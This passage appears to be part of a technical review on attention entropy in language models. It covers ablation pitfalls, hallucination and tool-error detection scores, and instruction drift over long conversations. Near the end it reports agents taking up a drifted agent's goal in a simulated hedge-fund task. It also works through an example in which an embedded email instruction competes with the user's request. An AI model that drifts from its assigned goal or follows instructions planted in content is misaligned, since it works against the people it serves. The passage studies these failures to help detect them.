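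Compensation can hide even more of a head's contribution. If the second head is in a later layer, disabling the first may change the second's input and raise its contribution from 3 to 5. The total then falls only from 6 to 5, so the first head appears to have contributed 1 instead of 3. To detect this, researchers can hold the other heads' outputs at their original values while disabling the first. Disabling a whole group at once, as in the OLMo-2 experiment, also reduces the problem if the group includes the heads that would compensate.

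Ablation can exaggerate a head's importance too. Setting its output to zero may give later layers an input unlike any in training, which can be enough to make the model fail. In the counting study, disabling one first-layer head caused repetition on all 100 inputs. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* therefore left that head intact in the controls for immediate counting. Otherwise, some control models would have broken down completely, and the broad heads would have looked less important by comparison than they were.

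Entropy can help researchers choose which heads to test. Takmaz and colleagues gave Dutch language models short stories in which a character "again" ate an apple after earlier eating only a pear. In one version, the story also mentioned an apple that the character had not eaten, which made the word "apple" less surprising to the models. This mention raised entropy in some heads and lowered it in others.

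Takmaz and colleagues then took the 25 heads in a medium-sized GPT-2 model whose entropy had changed most and set their value vectors to zero, leaving the attention weights unchanged. This changed the probability the model assigned to "apple" in the stories that had mentioned an apple earlier, but not in those that had mentioned only pears. The heads therefore seem to help connect "again" with earlier events, although a comparison with 25 random heads is needed to show that the effect is specific to them. Entropy had risen in some of the selected heads and fallen in others, so the direction of the change did not identify the useful heads.

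## How well entropy detects failures in running models

In a large model, researchers rarely know which token each head should attend to, but they can often check whether the model's answer was right. Several 2026 studies therefore measure attention entropy while a model reads or writes an answer and test how well it separates wrong answers from right ones. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

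### Supported and invented answers

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports the highest scores. Each question in the HaluEval-QA dataset comes with a passage of evidence, a correct answer and a hallucinated answer, which is fluent but lacks factual support. Aiersilan gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the passage, the question and one of the answers. He then computed the entropy of the last answer token's attention row in each head and averaged it over the heads of the first, middle or last layer. Hallucinated answers had higher entropy, most clearly in the first layer.

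The other three datasets have no evidence passage, and entropy did much worse on them. The table gives the AUROC for the best of the three layers, next to that of a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise hallucinations from the last token's vector:

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Probe, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | 0.941 | 0.902 | 0.866 | 0.997–0.998 |
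| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.603 | 0.581 | 0.489 | 0.904–0.915 |
| FEVER (claims about Wikipedia topics) | 0.686 | 0.580 | 0.609 | 0.921–0.960 |
| Synthetic (simple facts, such as capitals) | 0.639 | 0.774 | 0.683 | 0.998–1.000 |

The probe performed best in every comparison, but it needs labelled examples, and Aiersilan trained and tested it on the same dataset each time. It may have partly learned the style of the hallucinated answers, which GPT-style models wrote for HaluEval-QA.

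Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the first layer, where no token's vector contains information from any other token. The last token's query depends only on that token and its position, so its attention row can't reflect whether the passage supports the answer as a whole. It can reflect whether the answer's last word also occurs in the passage, or whether the answer ends with a name or a full stop. To test this, one could make all answers end with the same token and check whether entropy still does better than a count of shared words.

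### Wrong answers that the model wrote itself

The benchmark supplied the answers in Aiersilan's study, so high entropy there doesn't show that a model is about to make a mistake. In *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, More and Pawar (2026) had two Qwen2.5 models solve mathematics problems and tried to predict which final answers were wrong. One classifier used attention features, including the mean and maximum entropy over the solution and the variation between layers. The other used next-token entropy and the probability of the output.

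| Problems and model | AUROC, output features | AUROC, attention features |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500, 1.5 billion | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| MATH-500, 3 billion | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The attention features' lead grows down the table only because the output features get worse faster. In the last test, a high maximum entropy predicted failure, but a high mean counted in favour of a correct answer. Since the two usually rise together, the classifier may be measuring how far the maximum is above the mean. This result doesn't support a simple alarm for high mean entropy.

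Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, fixed the direction in advance. For each attention row they computed

$$1-\sum_j a_j^2,$$

which is 0 when one token has all the weight and approaches 1 when many share it. This is also the sum of the softmax sensitivities $a_j(1-a_j)$, so further training changes a sharp row less than a diffuse one. They reasoned that diffuse rows belong to associations that training hasn't settled, and that answers resting on them are more likely to be wrong.

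Averaged over all heads and tokens, this measure reached an AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets, without training on labelled answers. The next-best training-free score, also based on attention, reached 0.685, and next-token entropy reached 0.646. A hidden-state probe trained on one dataset and applied to another reached 0.739. The result is fairly broad, but next-token entropy did better on Llama-3.1-8B, and another measure did better on Gemma-4-12B.

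The explanation based on training has some support. Ostmeier and colleagues compared successive training checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model and found that the measure fell more on questions the model had just learned than on others. The difference was only about 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Attention sinks can dominate this measure. If a head puts 80% of its weight on a sink, the value is 0.36 when the rest is spread evenly over 50 content tokens and 0.35 when it is spread over only three. Lowering the sink's share to 70%, with 50 content tokens, raises the value to 0.51. The measure could therefore separate right from wrong answers mainly by how much weight the heads put on the sink, and reveal little about how they divide the rest among the content.

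### Models that differ

*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on questions from TruthfulQA and NQ-Open. GPT-4 labelled the answers, and its labels matched manual labels for 87% to 92% of 100 sampled prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, attention was more diffuse in hallucinated answers. In Phi-4, attention was about equally diffuse either way, but in most heads tokens attended more to themselves when the answer was hallucinated.

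One passage reports significant differences in Qwen3-32B's attention entropy, while another reports no noticeable change. The first passage also calls Qwen the model with the fewest heads, although it has the most, with 64 layers of 64 heads each. The passage probably means that Qwen had the fewest heads with a significant difference, which would fit the second passage.

Entropy added little to the detector that Jalilifard and colleagues built. Its other features measured how much tokens attend to one another instead of to themselves. Adding entropy raised the AUROC by an average of 0.011 across 16 tests, with gains ranging from 0.004 to 0.017. The gain was larger for Phi-4 (0.015) than for Llama (0.008), even though Phi-4's average entropy barely changed. Entropy can rise in some heads and fall in others, and a trained classifier can use these changes even when they cancel out in the average.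 Jalilifard and colleagues acknowledge that their features can't distinguish a failure to share context from an ordinary attention sink or a gap in the model's knowledge.

### Tool errors and spectral entropy

Language model agents call external tools, such as a calendar or a database. A call can look valid but contain an invented function name or a wrong parameter. Noël (2026), in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, tried to detect such errors with four statistics, including spectral entropy.

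To compute spectral entropy, Noël treats the tokens as a network whose links are the attention weights, averaged over heads and over both directions. The calculation then splits the token vectors into patterns that vary slowly or quickly across those links, and takes the entropy of how the vectors' squared size is divided among the patterns. Unlike the entropy of an attention row, spectral entropy can differ between two inputs with identical attention, because their token vectors can differ.

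Single thresholds caught nearly all errors, but mainly by flagging nearly everything:

| | Mistral 7B, spectral entropy in layer 3 | Llama 3.1 8B, smoothness in layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 1,000 calls | 207 | 217 |
| Errors caught | 196 | 213 |
| Flagged calls that were errors | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Calls flagged, approximately | 890 | 900 |
| Errors caught by flagging as many at random | 184 | 196 |

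Smoothness measures how similar the vectors of strongly linked tokens are. Its AUROC in this Llama layer was only 0.541, so Noël's description of it as a near-perfect detector is misleading. Spectral entropy had higher AUROCs, from 0.74 to 0.78, when Noël chose the best layer for each model. A combination of five statistics reached 0.900 on Mistral.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the results can inflate a score, though less so with more examples. Four statistics in 32 layers give 128 candidates. If all were useless and unrelated, and the direction of the best one were also chosen afterwards, it would typically reach an AUROC of about 0.70 on 100 calls with 20 errors. On 1,000 calls it would reach only about 0.56, so selection alone can't explain an AUROC of 0.78 on that many calls. The 0.900 score is harder to judge because there are about 265 million ways to choose five of the 128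 candidates. In Aiersilan's study, choosing the best of three useless layers would add only about 0.02 on 400 answers, far too little to explain the HaluEval-QA result.

### Answer length and prompt format

Longer answers raise many entropy measures even when attention works normally, because attention can spread over more tokens. They also have more chances to produce an unusually high value. If hard problems lead to longer answers and more mistakes, the maximum entropy that More and Pawar used would predict failure even when attention works normally.

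Jalilifard and colleagues' entropy feature depends directly on sequence length. They computed the joint entropy of a head's whole attention matrix. Since every full row sums to 1, this equals the average row entropy plus log *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens. Doubling *T* adds 0.69 nats even if the average row entropy stays the same. Ostmeier and colleagues' measure is less sensitive to length, since evenly spread attention gives 0.99 over 100 tokens and 0.999 over 1,000.

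Prompt format can matter just as much. In Ostmeier and colleagues' tests, the question averaged about 26 tokens in TriviaQA but over 1,240 in HotpotQA, where it includes supporting documents, so a fixed raw-entropy threshold would mean different things on the two datasets, even for the same model.

The simplest control for length is to score length alone as a detector. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) includes such checks for its attention measure, using TriviaQA and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A stricter control would compare right and wrong answers of the same length.

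### Drift from instructions in long conversations

In a long conversation, a model may gradually stop following its system prompt, the instructions it received at the start. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) linked this drift to a drop in the attention it gets. In LLaMA2-7B, the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant within each turn but dropped significantly from one turn to the next. Uniform dilution doesn't explain this pattern, because if attention were spread evenly over all tokens, the share would shrink smoothly with each new one. The study reports that the drop in attention and the drift occur together, but doesn't claim that one causes the other.

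*Steering Conversational Large Language Models for Long Emotional Support Conversations* (2024) proposed a narrower measure, attention to the tokens that describe a support strategy. It did so because replies became more general as conversations grew longer, whatever strategy the prompt prescribed.

Stronger evidence comes from an intervention. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave a 160-million-parameter Pythia model two different prompts followed by the same text, then measured how quickly the difference between the resulting token vectors faded. In a late layer, the difference shrank roughly as the distance from the prompt to the power −0.65, or about 15-fold between 16 and 1,024 tokens. Xiang then raised the logits of the prompt tokens by the logarithm of the context length divided by the prompt length:

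| Intervention | Power | Shrinkage from 16 to 1,024 tokens | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.65 | 15-fold | – |
| Boost on the prompt | −0.25 | 3-fold | 16.1% |
| Same boost on an equally long stretch after the prompt | −0.53 | 9-fold | 10.3% |

The comparison in the last row makes this good evidence that attention to the prompt itself slows forgetting. A milder boost made the model follow instructions better but also echo them. Attention weights alone were a poor guide to how fast the prompt's influence faded in the trained model, because much of the weight went to sinks, which carried no prompt-specific information.

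Xiang also recorded attention entropy during training, rather than during a conversation. Between steps 128 and 512, normalised entropy in the last layer fell from 0.95 to 0.54, while the model began to forget its prompt faster. If high entropy were a general sign of forgetting, the model should have forgotten more slowly as entropy fell.

*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) combines attention to the prompt, next-token entropy and changes in the hidden state into one index. The index detected severe repetition with an AUROC of 0.976. Low attention to the prompt scored 0.307 by itself, below the chance level of 0.5, so repetitive outputs tended to have more attention on the prompt than other outputs did. The paper cautions that the index doesn't cover departures from instructions unless they show up as repetition.

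None of these studies measured how well attention entropy predicts drift within a conversation, and the share of attention on the instructions can't substitute for entropy.

### Another aim, or a forgotten one?

A fall in attention to the original instructions could mean that the model has lost track of them or that it is following something else in the context. *HIPO* (2026), which describes a training method that gives system instructions priority over user requests, measures the attention on each separately at the start of a response. This can show whether attention has moved from one to the other, but the paper warns that attention weights aren't strict causal proof.

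The clearest evidence of models taking up another aim is behavioural. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a hedge fund in a simulated stock market. Recent models mostly kept to this goal under pressure, but when they received the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its behaviour. The history seems to have given them a competing aim, though they could also have lost track of their original goal.

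*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levels off over many turns and that reminding the model of its goal reduces it. This doesn't show whether the model had lost track of the goal or a competing goal had outweighed it, because a reminder would help in both cases. Asking the model to state its original goal would be more informative. If the model states the goal correctly and then acts against it, it still has access to the goal, although stating a goal and acting on it are different tasks.

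A model can still follow an instruction while paying little attention to it. For example, it can obey a request to write in French by continuing its own French text. After 512 generated tokens, Xiang could still identify the prompt's language from the generated text with 81% to 84% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A test for degradation

To separate degradation from purposeful focus, an experiment needs prompts in which the relevant tokens are known. It could then proceed as follows:

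1. Compare failures with cases the model handles correctly, keeping the number of visible tokens, the prompt format and the final token the same.
2. Choose the heads, the layers and the expected direction of change on one set of prompts, and score them on another.
3. For each attention row, record the sink's weight, the content entropy, the weight on the relevant tokens and the weight on any competing instruction.
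4. Change which tokens the heads attend to, and check whether the output changes.

Takmaz and colleagues show why the second step matters. They chose heads using one set of stories with "again", and disabling those heads had similar effects in a second set of "again" stories. In stories with "too", disabling them also changed the model's predictions in the condition that had been unaffected in the "again" stories.

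In the fourth step, swapping the attention weights of two tokens changes where attention goes but not its entropy. Xiang's method of boosting logits is better for restoring lost weight, with an equal boost to unrelated tokens as a control. Researchers should also change groups of heads together, since other heads can compensate when only one is changed.

An attention head shows degradation if it gives the relevant tokens less weight than it does in matched cases that the model answers correctly, and if restoring that weight corrects the answer. A change in entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for degradation.

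### Four heads under the test

Suppose a user asks for a reply in English, but the prompt also contains an email that says "ANSWER IN FRENCH". The model should follow the user. There are 1,001 visible tokens, including a sink, and for simplicity each instruction is a single token. Three heads each put 95% of their weight on one token and spread the rest evenly. In another, diluted head, the user's instruction has a logit 4 higher than every other token.

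| Head | Raw entropy (nats) | Sink weight | Content entropy (nats) | Weight on the user's instruction | Weight on the email's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink-bound | 0.54 | 0.95 | 6.91 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Retrieval | 0.54 | 0.00005 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.00005 |
| Diluted | 6.75 | 0.0009 | 6.75 | 0.05 | 0.0009 |
| Fixed on the wrong instruction | 0.54 | 0.00005 | 0.54 | 0.00005 | 0.95 |

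Raw entropy is the same for the sink-bound, retrieval and wrong-instruction heads because their rows contain the same weights in a different order. It therefore fails to separate three of the six possible pairs of heads. Content entropy distinguishes the sink-bound head from the other two, but not the retrieval head from the wrong-instruction head, which follows the email. Separating those two requires measuring the weight on each instruction.

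The diluted head stands out here because it has almost no sink. If a sink received 95% of its attention weight and the other weights kept their proportions, its raw entropy would also be 0.54, and all six pairs would look alike. Even without a sink, its entropy of 6.75 nats is close to the 6.91 nats of a head that correctly averages the whole text.

The interventions then test what each head contributes:

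- **Sink-bound head.** If it also rests on the sink when the model answers correctly, its low entropy is normal. Moving weight to the user's instruction tests whether the head should have been active. If a French reply then becomes English, staying idle contributed to the mistake.
- **Retrieval head.** If the model stops replying in English when the user's instruction and an unrelated word swap weights, the head's focus was useful.
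- **Diluted head.** With only 20 visible tokens, the same lead of 4 would give the user's instruction 74% of the weight. Adding 3.96 to its logit restores that share at 1,001 tokens. If this repairs the reply and the same boost on an unrelated word doesn't, dilution contributed to the failure.
- **Head fixed on the wrong instruction.** If the reply changes from French to English when the two instructions swap weights, the head's choice of target caused the mistake. If it stays French, other heads may be carrying the email's instruction. Neither result shows whether the model mistook the email for the user's request or took it up as a new aim.
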